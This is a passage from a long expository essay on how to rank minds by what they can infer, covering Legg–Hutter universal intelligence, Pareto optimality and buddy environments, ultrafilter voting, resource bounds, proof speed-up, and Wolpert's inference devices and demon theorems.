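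The halting oracle can be at the top of the ranking if the learner may ask it unlimited questions, but Fortnow and colleagues show that it adds no learning power, and so falls to the bottom, if the learner may ask only finitely many about each function. In that case an ordinary program can imitate the oracle well enough. When the learner asks whether some program halts, the imitation runs that program for longer and longer, answering "no" until it halts and "yes" afterwards. Each answer is eventually right, so with finitely many questions there is a point after which all the answers are right. From then on, the learner makes the same guesses that it would make with the real oracle. The argument doesn't apply to Gold's procedure, which never stops asking questions, even after it has found the right program.

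### Agents that act

The learners discussed so far only observe data. Their guesses don't affect the data, and a wrong guess does no harm as long as they eventually drop it. But people and robots act on their conclusions, so a single mistake can be irreversible.

The usual model of such agents comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of AI that studies learning from rewards. At each step the agent chooses an action, and the environment gives it an observation and a reward. The agent's policy is the rule that determines its next action from everything that has happened so far.

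Hutter's relation "more or equally intelligent", mentioned earlier, orders agents by expected reward. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, turned this relation into a numerical score, meant to apply to any machine. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, write the score of a policy π as a weighted sum, which with the standard weights is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(ν)) · V(π, ν)

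The sum runs over all environments ν that a program can simulate, in a slightly loose sense of "simulate". V(π, ν) is the total reward that π can expect in ν, with later rewards discounted and the total scaled to lie between 0 and 1. K(ν) is the length in bits of the shortest program for ν. An environment whose shortest program is 10 bits long has a weight of 1/1,024, and one whose shortest program is 20 bits long has a weight of about one in a million. AIXI, an ideal agent that Hutter invented and that no computer can run, has the highest possible score.

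The weights favour simple environments. Legg and Hutter connect this with Occam's razor, the principle of preferring simple explanations. Their example is Raven's matrices, an intelligence test in which the right answer continues the simplest pattern that fits the shapes shown.

### Why dominance ranks nobody

The inferential ordering suggests a way to compare agents without weights. Agent A ranks at least as high as agent B if A can expect at least as much reward as B in every environment. A policy is Pareto optimal if no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. Hutter proved in *Self-Optimizing and Pareto-Optimal Policies in General Environments based on Bayes-Mixtures* that policies like AIXI's are Pareto optimal, and *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* treats this as a necessary condition for an ideal agent.

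Leike and Hutter proved that if all computable environments count, every policy is Pareto optimal, however foolish. Suppose that a challenger does better than policy π in some environment. Then there must be some history of actions, observations and rewards after which the two policies first act differently. A "buddy environment" reproduces this history, then gives the agent the maximum reward forever if its next action is the one π would choose, and nothing forever otherwise. Policy π does better than the challenger in this environment, so the challenger doesn't rank strictly above it.

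Any two agents are therefore either tied in every environment or incomparable. A brilliant robot doesn't rank above one that never moves, because in some environments the only way to earn reward is to keep still. Excluding complicated environments doesn't change this, since the buddy environment needs only a finite number of internal states. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) restates the theorem for any class that contains the computable environments.

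Buddy environments resemble Whiteley's sentence about Lucas, but the rule that excluded that sentence doesn't exclude them. For example, a room where pressing the left button brings lifelong happiness and the right button brings ruin can be described without mentioning any agent.

The trouble arises because some choices are irreversible and agents are required to do well in every environment. Learners of functions avoid it because a wrong guess carries no penalty. The improved learner described above could try g first and lose nothing, whereas an agent that tries the wrong button may never recover. To rank agents by dominance, one has to leave out some environments, and choosing which ones is a substantive judgment about which situations an intelligent agent ought to handle.

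### Weights rank everybody, but which weights?

The Legg–Hutter score avoids this problem because many good results can outweigh one bad one. Suppose two agents, A and B, do equally well in every environment except a maze and a card game. A gets 0.9 in the maze and 0.1 in the card game, and B gets the reverse. If the shortest program for the maze has 3 bits and the shortest for the card game has 5, the weights are 1/8 and 1/32, and A's overall score is higher by 0.075. If the lengths are swapped, B's score is higher by the same amount.

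Those lengths depend on the reference machine, which is in effect the programming language used to write the programs. Switching languages changes all lengths by at most a fixed number of bits, because a program can always include a translator. This makes the choice of language unimportant for many theoretical purposes, but a change of 20 bits multiplies or divides a weight by about a million, which can easily reverse a ranking.

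Leike and Hutter show that, for any version of AIXI, one can choose a reference machine that gives it a score close to 0 while other agents score close to 1. They construct an environment in which AIXI's first action leads to zero reward forever and any other first action leads to the maximum reward forever. They then choose the reference machine so that this environment gets almost all the weight.

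They also show that for any computable policy, including doing nothing, there is a reference machine that gives the policy almost the highest possible score. This machine puts heavy weight on an environment that behaves normally as long as the agent follows the policy and gives zero reward forever after the first departure. An AIXI that uses these weights as its initial beliefs will keep following the policy unless it expects very little reward from doing so. It never sees evidence against these beliefs, because following the policy produces exactly the observations it would see in a normal world. For example, it could get stuck predicting only a third of the bits in a sequence correctly, when tossing a coin would get half right.

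Leike and Hutter regard these reference machines as unnatural, but they have no definition of a natural one. They discuss an attempt to find one by Markus Müller, who weighted machines by how easily they can simulate one another and found that no stable set of weights exists. One could require the reference machine to have a short translator into some standard language, but then somebody has to choose that language. Set theorists who say that natural theories are linearly ordered by consistency strength have the same difficulty defining "natural".

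Another option is to accept only rankings that hold under every choice of weights. As with the examiner's marks for correct conclusions, this reduces to dominance, and Leike and Hutter's theorem shows that dominance never ranks one agent strictly above another.

So the score can rank agents only relative to a reference machine. People who agree on a machine, or on a range of environments they care about, can still use the score to make their standards explicit. But people can't use it to settle disputes about which environments matter.

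### Letting environments vote

Alexander (2019), in *Intelligence via ultrafilters*, also objects that an agent's Legg–Hutter score depends almost entirely on environments with a complexity below 100 bits, even though almost all environments are more complex than that. Alexander's alternative uses no numerical weights. It treats environments as voters in an election, and each one votes for whichever agent earns more reward there, or for a tie. The size of the win makes no difference. Alexander defends this by noting that one can multiply all the rewards in an environment by 10,000 without changing anything else about it.

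Simple majority voting among environments doesn't work, because it can produce a cycle. Suppose three agents rank A, B, C from best to worst in one environment, B, C, A in a second, and C, A, B in a third. Then A beats B in two environments, B beats C in two, and C beats A in two. Other voting methods have problems too. Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem shows that, with finitely many voters, every method that meets a few reasonable conditions lets a single voter decide everything.

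With infinitely many voters there are other possibilities. Alexander takes an infinite list of environments and uses an ultrafilter, a way of deciding which blocs of environments win elections. It has four properties:

- The empty bloc doesn't win.
- If a bloc wins, so does any larger bloc that contains it.
- If two blocs win, so does the bloc of environments that belong to both.
- For every bloc, either it wins or the bloc of all the other environments wins.

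For any two agents A and B, the environments divide into those where A earns more, those where B earns more, and those where they tie. The four properties imply that exactly one of these three blocs wins, so every pair of agents can be compared. The comparisons also cannot form a cycle. If A earns more than B throughout a winning bloc, and B earns more than C throughout a winning bloc, then A earns more than C wherever the two blocs overlap, and by the third property that overlap also wins.

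In one kind of ultrafilter, a single environment decides every election. Alexander rejects this kind because, for any agent and any one environment, another agent can earn the same reward there by repeating the first agent's actions without observing anything. Alexander therefore uses "free" ultrafilters, in which no single environment decides. Mathematicians can prove that free ultrafilters exist and that nobody can give an explicit example. The resulting ranking is total, but in difficult cases nobody can work out how two agents rank.

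If A outperforms B in all but finitely many of the listed environments, A wins under every free ultrafilter. This might happen with a restricted list, such as Alexander's example of games of chess against an infinite list of programs. But if the list contains all computable environments, any two agents that act differently in at least one of them will each outperform the other in infinitely many, since there are endless variations on the buddy environment. A then wins under some free ultrafilters and B under others. Alexander accepts that different "electorates" (each a list of environments plus an ultrafilter) rank agents differently, and suggests that they may measure different kinds of intelligence.

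The choice can also reflect attitudes to risk. Alexander imagines modifying an agent so that it stops acting once it has earned a certain reward. If environments can punish agents as well as reward them, stopping early sometimes avoids losses and sometimes forgoes further rewards. Whether the cautious agent counts as more intelligent than the original depends on how one weighs safe gains against larger, riskier ones.

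Suppose that A is good at one half of the listed environments and B at the other half, and that the first observation always reveals which half they are in. They can form a team that uses this observation to act like whichever member is better suited. Alexander proves that when every comparison must produce a verdict, the team always ties with one of its members instead of ranking above both, because one half of the environments is a winning bloc and performance in the other half doesn't affect the result. Alexander concedes that real intelligence may be less monolithic than these comparisons make it. Comparing rewards in every environment, without any voting, would rank the team strictly above both members if each did worse than the other outside its own half. But that judgment is possible only because the team copies its members' actions exactly, and it conflicts with Leike and Hutter's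 theorem once the list includes all computable environments.

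## How time, memory and tools change what a mind "can" infer

The provers compared earlier could use proofs of any length, and the learners could keep changing their guesses without a time limit, but real minds have limited time. This limit matters for the inferential ordering because, with unlimited time, almost any mind seems able to infer whatever any other can.

### The collapse objection

A universal computer is a machine that can run any program if it has enough time and memory. A patient person with a pencil and endless paper is universal too, because they can carry out a program's instructions by hand. Suppose a machine infers something this person could never work out unaided. The person can follow the machine's program line by line and write down the same conclusion, so they seem to rank at least as high as the machine. By the same argument, anyone who can follow simple instructions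 would rank at least as high as every machine.

Scientific American's *The Physical Origin of Universal Computing* describes physicist David Deutsch's principle that a universal computer can simulate any physical process, such as a supernova. Brains are physical, so a computer could also simulate any person, and people and machines would all rank equally.

In Dwarkesh Patel's podcast interview *David Deutsch*, Deutsch argues that artificial minds as general as ours would be capable of only the same kinds of thought as people. He says that brains can run any program, subject to limits of speed and memory, and that people can overcome those limits with better hardware. If somebody builds a computer that thinks faster than a brain, we can use it to speed up our own thinking. The astronomer Martin Rees has suggested that aliens might understand things as far beyond us as quantum mechanics is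 beyond apes. Deutsch replies that any special part of a brain that made this possible would be a computer, so an artificial device could do the same job for us.

Deutsch accepts that a similar argument applies to apes. He guesses that intricate changes to an ape's neurons could give it a fully human intellect. If the ordering counted everything a mind could infer after such changes, apes would rank as high as physicists. This is a good reason to use a narrower sense of "can" when ranking minds, though it doesn't refute Deutsch, who is talking about what minds could come to understand.

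### What the patient person lacks

The person may, for example, lack the program. Deutsch mentions a friend, Brett Hall, who would like to speak Mandarin. Nothing about Hall's brain prevents him from learning it, but Deutsch predicts that he never will, because he won't want it enough to go through the process. Hall can't follow an argument in Mandarin now, though he could learn to.

Patel asks about the 21 to 24 percent of Americans who, according to a literacy survey, can't do things like total a bank deposit slip. Deutsch says they could learn about quantum computing if they first learned the language and culture it depends on. Even if he is right, they can't make those inferences today. Giving them a program that makes the inferences would also break the rule that both reasoners start with the same information.

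The person may also not understand what they are doing. The blog post *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI* gives the example of its writer in kindergarten, who knew enough arithmetic to carry out any computation one step at a time but would have had no idea why he was doing it or how it related to anything else. Suppose he follows a program for checking whether a bridge is safe, and the last step is to write "1". If he doesn't know that "1" means the bridge will hold, he can't use the result to decide whether to cross. It seems wrong to say he has inferred that the bridge is safe.

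Even someone who understands a program may have no reason to believe its output. A prover limited to PA can list all the theorems of PA + Con(PA), including Con(PA) itself, but it still can't prove Con(PA).

A clerk who knows the axioms of Peano arithmetic (PA) can write out every string of symbols in order of length and check whether each is a proof. This requires no insight or borrowed program. Given unlimited time, the clerk will find every theorem that a brilliant mathematician could prove from the same axioms, so the two tie.

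But suppose the shortest proof of some theorem is 100 symbols long, in an alphabet of ten symbols. There are 10^100 strings of that length. Checking a billion every second, the clerk would need 10^91 seconds to go through them all, and the universe is only about 4 × 10^17 seconds old. Deutsch likewise concedes that the age of the universe wouldn't be long enough for us to solve many instances of the travelling salesman problem, which is to find the shortest route through a list of cities. He deliberately separates limits of time and memory from limits on what is computable at all. That is reasonable if the question is what computers could do in principle, but actual minds differ mostly in what they can do in the time they have.

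### Truths that some minds can't reach

In *Can We Solve the Mind-Body Problem?*, the philosopher Colin McGinn argues that some problems would remain out of reach however long we worked on them. He calls a type of mind "cognitively closed" to a theory if its ways of forming concepts can't lead it to understand that theory. Monkeys, for example, presumably can't understand electrons. McGinn also describes a mind whose ideas are all copies of its perceptions, as David Hume thought ours were. This mind might notice that something about the physical world needed explaining, but it could never think of atoms, because it can't perceive them.

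McGinn thinks we are in this position when we ask how brains produce consciousness. He assumes that some natural property of the brain explains it, and argues that we can't discover this property by introspection or by studying the brain. Introspection tells us about our experiences but not about how they depend on the brain. He also argues that the true theory of consciousness would explain how a bat's brain produces the experience of finding its way by echolocation. To understand the theory, we would apparently have to understand what that experience is like, which McGinn thinks humans can't do.

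If McGinn is right, more time won't make all minds equal, but the differences he describes need not produce a single ranking. He compares minds to bodies, which differ in shape as well as size. A bat with human-level intelligence might understand echolocation but not colour vision, in which case neither bats like that nor humans would rank above the other.

Deutsch thinks that anyone who calls a problem insoluble should explain why, since otherwise one could say it about any problem. McGinn offers an explanation, but Vlerick and Boudry (2017), in *Psychological Closure Does Not Entail Cognitive Closure*, argue that it supports a weaker conclusion. They distinguish being unable to produce a true theory from being unable to grasp it intuitively. Perhaps nobody can picture a particle being in two places at once, but physicists can still use quantum mechanics to describe particles accurately.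 McGinn's arguments are about how baffling consciousness seems, so at most they show that we will never find the true theory intuitive. The bat argument has the same weakness, because scientists might be able to state and test a theory of bat experience without knowing what it is like to be a bat.

This objection seems right, though Vlerick and Boudry don't claim to have shown that people can discover every truth. Their distinction also helps define what should count as an inference. The physicist who can't picture a particle in two places still knows what questions the equations answer and can use the results, unlike the kindergartner with the bridge program. That is enough for an inference, even if the conclusion doesn't feel intuitive.

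### Minds that don't see everything that follows

Philosophers have often modeled knowledge without limits on time or memory. In a common model, an agent knows whatever is true in every possible world that fits its information. If one fact implies another, the second is true in every world where the first is, so an agent that knows the first automatically knows the second. Philosophers call this logical omniscience.

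In an example from *Constraints on physical reality arising from a formalization of knowledge* (Wolpert, 2017), someone multiplies two huge prime numbers and tells an agent the product. Only one pair of primes has that product, so the model implies that the agent knows both primes, even if it has no computer to help with the hard task of finding them. Logical omniscience has the same effect on the inferential ordering as unlimited time, because agents that miss no logical consequences all draw the same conclusions from the same premises.

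Wolpert also objects that in such models a rock on the moon can "know" whether it is in sunlight, because its temperature depends on whether it is. He thinks an agent that knows something must be able to answer questions about it correctly. In his alternative theory, an agent can know A, and know that A implies B, without knowing B.

Cherniak (1981) asks in *Minimal Rationality* how much an agent must infer to count as having beliefs at all. An agent can't infer everything that follows from its beliefs, because there are infinitely many consequences. Cherniak says that humans are in a "finitary predicament", with limited time and cognitive capacities, and that even a creature with the resources of the whole galaxy would be too. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Resource Bounded Agents* extends this point to every known agent.

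An agent that inferred nothing wouldn't have beliefs. Suppose we say a man believes that it is raining, that the dam will break if it rains, and that he will drown if the dam breaks. If he wants to live but never draws the obvious conclusion and never moves, our description of his beliefs doesn't help us predict what he will do. Cherniak therefore requires an agent to make some, but not necessarily all, of the sound inferences that seem useful to it. The agent must also be able to pick out useful inferences. An agent that goes from p to "p and p", then to "p and p and p", and so on, never makes a mistake, but Cherniak denies that it has beliefs.

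This selection matters much more when time is short. With unlimited time, the clerk who tries every string proves as much as a mathematician who knows where to look, but in an afternoon the clerk proves almost nothing.

In *Feasible Inferences* (1981), Cherniak argues that a rational agent must be able to make some inferences, but that there may be no particular inference that every agent must be able to make. Very little of what we know about which inferences people find easy has to hold for other agents. So we can't rank minds by how far each gets through a list of inferences ordered from easy to hard, because a mind might make an inference that we find difficult and miss one that we find obvious.

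Memory limits inference as well. A person who remembers p on Monday and "if p then q" on Tuesday, but never thinks of both together, won't infer q. Cherniak (1983) objects that philosophers nearly always idealize memory, as W. V. Quine does in his influential model of human belief.

### Ranking under a budget

The natural response to the collapse objection is to compare what each mind can infer within a fixed number of steps, but the ranking may then depend on the number chosen.

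Suppose A needs 100n steps to solve a problem of size n, and B needs n² steps. For example, both might be looking for repeated names in a list of n names. B compares every name with every other, while A goes through the list once but spends longer on each name. With 2,500 steps, A can handle problems up to size 25 and B up to size 50, so B ranks above A. With 40,000 steps, A reaches size 400 and B only 200, so A ranks above B. They tie at 10,000 steps, when both reach size 100, and they also tie with unlimited steps.

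We can avoid choosing a budget by requiring A to do at least as well as B at every budget. Under this stricter ordering, A ranks at least as high as B if, for every set of premises and every number of steps T, A can infer within T steps everything that B can. This is still a preorder. If A ranks at least as high as B under it, A also does so when steps are unlimited, because A reaches every conclusion that B reaches at least as soon.

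The drawback is that many more pairs become incomparable, including A and B in the example. A single trivial question can prevent a ranking. A mind that outperforms B on every hard problem but takes slightly longer to add 2 and 2 doesn't rank above B.

Computer scientists often compare methods more loosely, ignoring constant factors. By this standard, mind A ranks at least as high as mind B if there is a fixed number c such that A, given c times as many steps as B, can always infer whatever B can. In the example, c = 100 is enough, because A's 100n steps are never more than 100 times B's n². No fixed number works in the other direction, because B needs n/100 times as many steps as A on a problem of size n, and this ratio grows without limit. So A ranks strictly above B.

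This version must allow any constant factor of slowdown, because a fixed limit such as "at most twice as slow" is not transitive, just as a fixed margin for reliability is not. But then a mind that takes 12 days for every second another needs counts as its equal.

In practice, it is usually better to choose a range of budgets that matters and require inclusion at every budget in it. A ranks above B for all budgets from, say, 20,000 to a million steps, and someone with long lists of names may not care about smaller budgets.

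There may be no top-ranked mind. Manuel Blum proved in 1967 that some computing tasks have no fastest program. For any program that does such a task, another program is far faster on all but finitely many inputs.

Tools change how much a mind can do with a given budget of time and memory. Few people can multiply two six-digit numbers in their heads, but many can do it on paper. Wolpert suggests that if an agent needs a computer to make a prediction, we can count the computer as part of the agent. That is sensible if we understand the ranking as comparing people together with their equipment. To compare the people themselves, we have to give them the same equipment, and even this can change the order, because paper helps someone with a poor memory more than someone with a good one. The same issue arises with AI models, whose results depend on how many attempts they get and what software they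 are run with.

### When a stronger system shortens proofs

PA + Con(PA) ranks above PA because it has more theorems, but it also has far shorter proofs of some of PA's own theorems. Gödel announced a result of this kind, now called the speed-up theorem, in 1936. An example uses the sentence S, "PA has no proof of this sentence with fewer than a googolplex symbols", where a googolplex is 10 to the power 10^100.

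If PA had such a short proof of S, then S would be false. The proof could be checked symbol by symbol within PA, so PA would prove both S and its negation. Therefore, if PA is consistent, it has no short proof of S, and S is true. PA can still prove S with a case-by-case check that no string of fewer than a googolplex symbols is a proof of S. This proof is finite, but nobody could ever write it down. PA + Con(PA) has a short proof, because the argument that S is true assumes only that PA is consistent.

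Gödel's own claim was about arithmetic of different orders. In first-order arithmetic, general statements can be about numbers. In second-order arithmetic they can also be about sets of numbers, in third-order about sets of those sets, and so on. *On Gödel's theorems on lengths of proofs I* (Buss, 1994) gave the first publicly known proof that each order shortens some proofs from the order below by more than any computable function can bound.

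Sentences that don't refer to themselves can show these savings too. Harvey Friedman found an example about trees (branching diagrams). In any long enough sequence of trees that grow slowly enough, one of the trees fits inside a later one. This statement has a short proof in second-order arithmetic. PA can prove a particular case of it, but the length of the shortest such proof is at least a tower of a thousand 2s, each the exponent of the one below.

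The logician George Boolos found an example in which the premises stay the same and only the logic changes. Read as statements about whole numbers, his premises are:

- f(n, 1) = 2
- f(1, n + 1) = f(1, n) + 2
- f(m + 1, n + 1) = f(m, f(m + 1, n))
- The number 1 has property D.
- If a number has D, so does the next number.

The conclusion is that f(5, 5) has D. This is harder to reach than it looks, because f grows extremely fast. f(1, n) is 2n, f(2, n) is 2^n, and f(3, n) is a tower of n 2s. f(5, 5) is far larger than the number of atoms in the universe.

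First-order logic can make general statements about things but not about their properties. It can prove the conclusion by showing that 2 has D, then 3, then 4, up to f(5, 5). Boolos showed that without lemmas, the shortest first-order proof has roughly f(5, 5) steps. *Mathematical Proof Assistants for Teaching Logic* (2026) adds that lemmas wouldn't help first-order logic, because the lemma it needs is a general statement about properties.

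Second-order logic allows such statements. Call a property "inductive" if 1 has it and n + 1 has it whenever n does, and call a number "reachable" if it has every inductive property. D is inductive, so every reachable number has D. One can then prove that f(1, n) is reachable whenever n is, and that if f(m, n) is reachable whenever n is, the same holds for f(m + 1, n). Applying the second fact four times shows that f(5, n) is reachable whenever n is. Since 5 is reachable, f(5, 5) is too, so it has D.

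In *Who Finds the Short Proof?* (2022), Benzmüller, Fuenmayor and colleagues gave Boolos's problem to several programs that search for proofs in logics of this richer kind. None could solve it unaided. When the researchers supplied two definitions, one of "inductive" and one expressing that f(x, y) is reachable, the programs found the necessary lemmas and finished the proof themselves. One program, E, needed only a few milliseconds when the researchers combined the two definitions into one. *Mathematical Proof Assistants for Teaching Logic* (2026) still describes a person supplying the definition.

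A short proof helps only if the reasoner can find it. The definitions gave the programs no new facts about f or D, and with unlimited time a program that searches every proof would succeed without them. In practice, though, the programs succeeded only when they had the definitions. A fair comparison under a budget should therefore give both reasoners the same definitions and hints as well as the same premises.

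### Is a faster copy more intelligent?

The philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguishes speed superintelligence, which can do everything a human mind can but much faster, from quality superintelligence, which is at least as fast as a human mind and much better at thinking. The simplest example of a difference in speed is between a mind and an exact copy of it that runs a thousand times as fast.

If the budget is a number of steps, a faster copy of a mind ties with the original, because both go through the same steps in the same order. If the budget is a number of seconds, the copy ranks at least as high, because by any deadline it has reached every conclusion the original has. It ranks strictly higher if it reaches some useful conclusion by a deadline that the original misses. Seconds are the right measure for someone who needs an answer by a certain day, while steps are better for judging how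 good a mind's methods are.

A fixed increase in speed can delay the point at which a better method overtakes a worse one, but can't prevent it. If B, which needs n² steps, runs ten times as fast as before while A's speed stays the same, B leads until A has taken 100,000 steps instead of 10,000. Speed helps even less with a method that needs 2^n steps, because running it a thousand times as fast adds only about ten to the size of problem it can solve in the same time.

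But A may overtake B too late for its better method to matter. If B runs a million times as fast as A, it stays ahead until A has taken ten billion steps, and perhaps nobody cares about problems that take A longer than that. To anyone who sees only the answers to smaller problems, B looks like the better reasoner.

Speed also gives no advantage when a mind has to wait for information. A physicist who thinks a thousand times as fast as a colleague still has to wait for the same experiment to finish.

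## When one reasoner can reproduce another

We can show that Alice can infer everything Bob can by showing that she can reproduce his reasoning. If she can always work out what he would answer, she can give his answers as her own. Wolpert turned this idea into a theorem about reasoners that are part of the physical world. Mitropolsky orders agents by a looser kind of reproduction, in which Alice only has to talk enough like Bob that he can't tell her from a copy of himself.

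### Inference devices

Wolpert (2007) points out in *Physical limits of inference* that observing, predicting and remembering have the same basic structure. In each, a reasoner considers a question, may adjust some equipment, and later answers yes or no. For example, a forecaster might ask herself at nine o'clock whether it will rain at noon, feed some measurements into a computer, and give her answer at eleven. She, the computer and the weather are all part of the same universe, so a complete history of the universe includes her question, her answer and the weather at noon.

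An inference device is a simple model of such a reasoner. Let U be the set of all histories of the universe that the laws of physics allow. The device consists of two functions on U:

- The setup function, X, gives the device's setup in each history. This includes the question and the settings of any equipment.
- The conclusion function, Y, gives the device's answer in each history, which is yes or no. Each answer must occur in at least one history.

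The device answers questions about some feature Γ of the history, such as the weather at noon. It "weakly infers" Γ if, for each possible value γ, it has a setup that guarantees a right answer to "Is Γ equal to γ?" Formally, for each γ there is a setup x such that in every history u where X(u) = x, the answer Y(u) is yes if Γ(u) = γ and no otherwise.

Wolpert gives an example with only three histories. Suppose that Γ is the weather at noon, which can be dry or wet.

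| History | Setup X | Conclusion Y | Weather Γ |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1 | yes | dry |
| b | 2 | no | dry |
| c | 1 | no | wet |

To infer the weather, the device needs one setup that works for "Will it be dry?" and one that works for "Will it be wet?" Setup 1 works for "Will it be dry?" because it occurs only in histories a and c, and the device answers correctly in both: yes in a, when it is dry, and no in c, when it is wet. Setup 2 works for "Will it be wet?" because it occurs only in b, when the weather is dry and the device correctly answers no. The device therefore weakly infers the weather.

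### Questions that defeat a device

Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined an intellect, now called Laplace's demon, that could predict the whole future because it knew every force and the position of everything in nature. Wolpert's "first demon theorem" implies that no universe could contain an intellect that always predicts that universe correctly.

The theorem states that every device fails to infer something. To prove it, let Γ be the device's own conclusion. To infer Γ, the device would need a setup that guarantees a right answer to "Is your answer no?" Yes is wrong because its answer is then yes, and no is wrong because its answer is then no. No such setup exists, so the device cannot infer Γ.

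This resembles Whiteley's sentence about Lucas, but the question doesn't have to mention the device. Suppose the demon answers at eleven, and the state of the universe at any moment fixes its state at every other moment. Let S be the set of noon states that follow from the possible states at eleven in which the demon is saying yes. We then ask the demon whether the universe at noon will be in a state outside S. The question is about where particles will be at noon, but the right answer is yes exactly when the demon says no.

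More computing power doesn't help, because the proof doesn't involve computation. Letting the demon answer after noon or putting the right answer in its program doesn't help either. Wolpert argues that it also wouldn't help Laplace to build a second demon to answer the questions the first can't, and an overseer to choose between them. The whole team would then be a single device, and there would be some question it couldn't answer correctly.

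Another device may still be able to answer the question that the first one cannot. One device infers another if it infers the other's conclusion. Two devices are "distinguishable" if every setup of one can occur together with every setup of the other. By the second demon theorem, no two distinguishable devices infer each other.

Suppose that Alice and Bob could each infer the other's answer. Alice would have a setup for "Is Bob's answer yes?", which would guarantee that her answer matched his. Bob would have a setup for "Is Alice's answer no?", which would guarantee that his answer was the opposite of hers. Since the two are distinguishable, these setups occur together in some history, where their answers would have to be both the same and opposite. Two forecasters who have to predict each other's forecasts are in this position, so they can't both be sure of being right.

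Weak inference can't rank devices, because three devices can each weakly infer the next in a circle. Wolpert proves this with an example that works roughly like this. Each device has a switch marked "same" and "opposite". Device 1's switch sets whether device 1's answer is the same as device 2's or the opposite. Device 2's switch relates its answer to device 3's in the same way, and device 3's relates its answer to device 1's. The answers are consistent as long as an even number of switches point to "opposite", so suppose the laws of physics ensure this. People can still set any two switches freely, and those two determine the position of the third.

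Each device infers the next one around the circle, because "same" gives the right answer to "Is its answer yes?" and "opposite" gives the right answer to "Is its answer no?" If weak inference were transitive, each device would also infer itself, which the first demon theorem rules out.

### Strong inference

Reproducing Bob's reasoning takes more than knowing what he will say today. Alice must be able to tell what he would say from any starting point, just as a program that emulates a calculator must give the right output for every input. Wolpert calls this strong inference. Alice strongly infers Bob if, for each of his setups and for each of the questions "Is Bob's answer yes?" and "Is Bob's answer no?", she has a setup that does two things:

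- It forces Bob to have that setup.
- It guarantees that she answers the question correctly.

Strong inference requires Alice to control Bob's setup, even though a program can emulate a calculator without pressing its buttons. Wolpert answers that this requirement depends partly on where we draw a device's boundary. If Alice can work out what Bob will say whatever weather data he receives, we can count the choice of his data as part of her setup, and the enlarged device then strongly infers Bob.

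If Alice strongly infers Bob, she infers everything he infers. The proof is short:

1. Take anything that Bob infers, such as the weather, and any question about it. Bob has a setup that guarantees a right answer.
2. Alice has a setup that forces Bob into that setup and guarantees that she correctly answers "Is Bob's answer yes?" Her answer is therefore the same as his.
3. His answer is right, so hers is too.

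So the inferential ordering follows from strong inference. Alice also ranks strictly above Bob, because she can infer his conclusion and he can't infer it himself.

However, the rule proposed earlier for sentences like Whiteley's would exclude that extra inference, because its truth depends on what Bob, one of the two reasoners, says. Under that rule, Alice still ranks at least as high as Bob, but the two may tie. For example, a machine that only emulates a weather forecaster can infer no more about the weather than the forecaster can.

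Strong inference is transitive. If Alice strongly infers Bob and Bob strongly infers Carol, Alice can force Bob into a setup that forces Carol into the desired setup, and then give Bob's answer about Carol. Therefore, no two devices can strongly infer each other. If they did, each would strongly infer itself and so infer its own conclusion, which is impossible.

Strong inference can therefore rank one reasoner above another, but it can never rank two as equal. Unlike the inferential ordering, it doesn't even hold between a device and itself.

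This shows that the converse of the ordering theorem fails, since every device trivially infers everything that it infers, but no device strongly infers itself. The converse can also fail for two different devices. For example, a light switch can be treated as a device that outputs yes when it is up and no when it is down. Wolpert proves that a device like this infers nothing, so any weather forecaster trivially infers everything the switch infers. But a forecaster who has no control over the switch doesn't strongly infer it.

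Strong inference also requires a larger device. Alice needs at least twice as many setups as Bob, because for each of his setups, the one that makes her agree with him can't be the one that makes her contradict him. A finite device therefore can't strongly infer an exact copy of itself. But Wolpert proves that for any device whose setups are each compatible with at least three histories, one can define another device that strongly infers it. Under that condition, there is no strongest device, just as there is no strongest prover, although a particular universe may not contain the stronger device.

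Wolpert uses a different relation to describe devices that work in the same way. Device A "mimics" device B if each of B's setups can be matched with a different setup of A, and B's answers with A's answers, so that the same combinations of setup and answer occur. Two devices that mimic each other are copies. This relation allows ties, but it ignores the outside world. Two identical thermometers in different rooms are copies, but each measures only the temperature of its own room, so neither can make all the inferences the other can.

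### Lucky answers and unreliable devices

Wolpert warns that a device's answers count even when they are right "by accident". In the example with three histories, the device always answers no in setup 2, and it is right only because setup 2 occurs only on dry days. A sign reading "no" that somebody puts up only in dry weather would be just as accurate. Similarly, if an instrument shows the wrong reading and the scientist's misreading happens to correct it, the two together still count as having inferred the right answer.

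These low standards make the demon theorems stronger, since even a lucky device can't do what the theorems rule out. But they are a problem in a ranking, because Alice may rank above Bob because of inferences that neither understands.

Wolpert suggests a stricter standard that requires a device to infer its own setup along with Γ, so that it knows which question it is answering. The device in the example fails this test. No setup guarantees a right answer to "Is it dry, and are you in setup 2?", because the device answers no in setup 2 and sometimes answers yes in setup 1. But the ordering theorem doesn't carry over directly to this standard, because it shows that Alice infers the weather together with Bob's setup, not her own.

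A more serious problem is that the ordering theorem assumes that Bob is never wrong. Wolpert assigns probabilities to histories and constructs a case in which Alice strongly infers Bob but is right only half the time, whatever her setup, while Bob answers each question correctly, say, 99 percent of the time. This is possible because strong inference only requires Alice to have some setup that reproduces each of Bob's, and those setups may occur only in rare histories where Bob does badly. Since real reasoners make mistakes, strong inference alone doesn't show that one of them ranks above another. Alice also has to be able to reproduce Bob in the situations where he is usually right.

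The second demon theorem is just as sensitive to small chances of error. Alice and Bob can't both be right when she has to agree with him and he has to contradict her, but if this combination is rare, each can infer the other almost perfectly. Wolpert recovers a limit by assuming that their setups are statistically independent. If each has two equally likely setups, and accuracy is measured from 0 (guessing) to 1 (always right), the product of their accuracies is at most 1/4. So if Alice predicts Bob perfectly, he can score at most 1/4 in predicting her.

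### Reproducing behaviour

Mitropolsky's "Turing ordering" generalizes Alan Turing's proposal to test whether a machine can pass as human in conversation. A ranks at least as high as B if B, judging whether it is talking to A or to another B, is right with probability at most 1/2 + ε, which is 55 percent when ε is 0.05. The ordering doesn't require A to know anything about B's setup.

Mitropolsky argues that if A can produce the same output as B, then A's hardware must be at least as powerful as B's. The argument is modeled on cryptography, where numbers generated by a program can replace random ones if no feasible test can distinguish the two.

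This relation may not be transitive. If A can imitate everything B does, and B can imitate C, we might expect A to imitate C by copying B's imitation. But A has only fooled B, who may never have asked for an imitation of C, and C may be better at spotting fakes.

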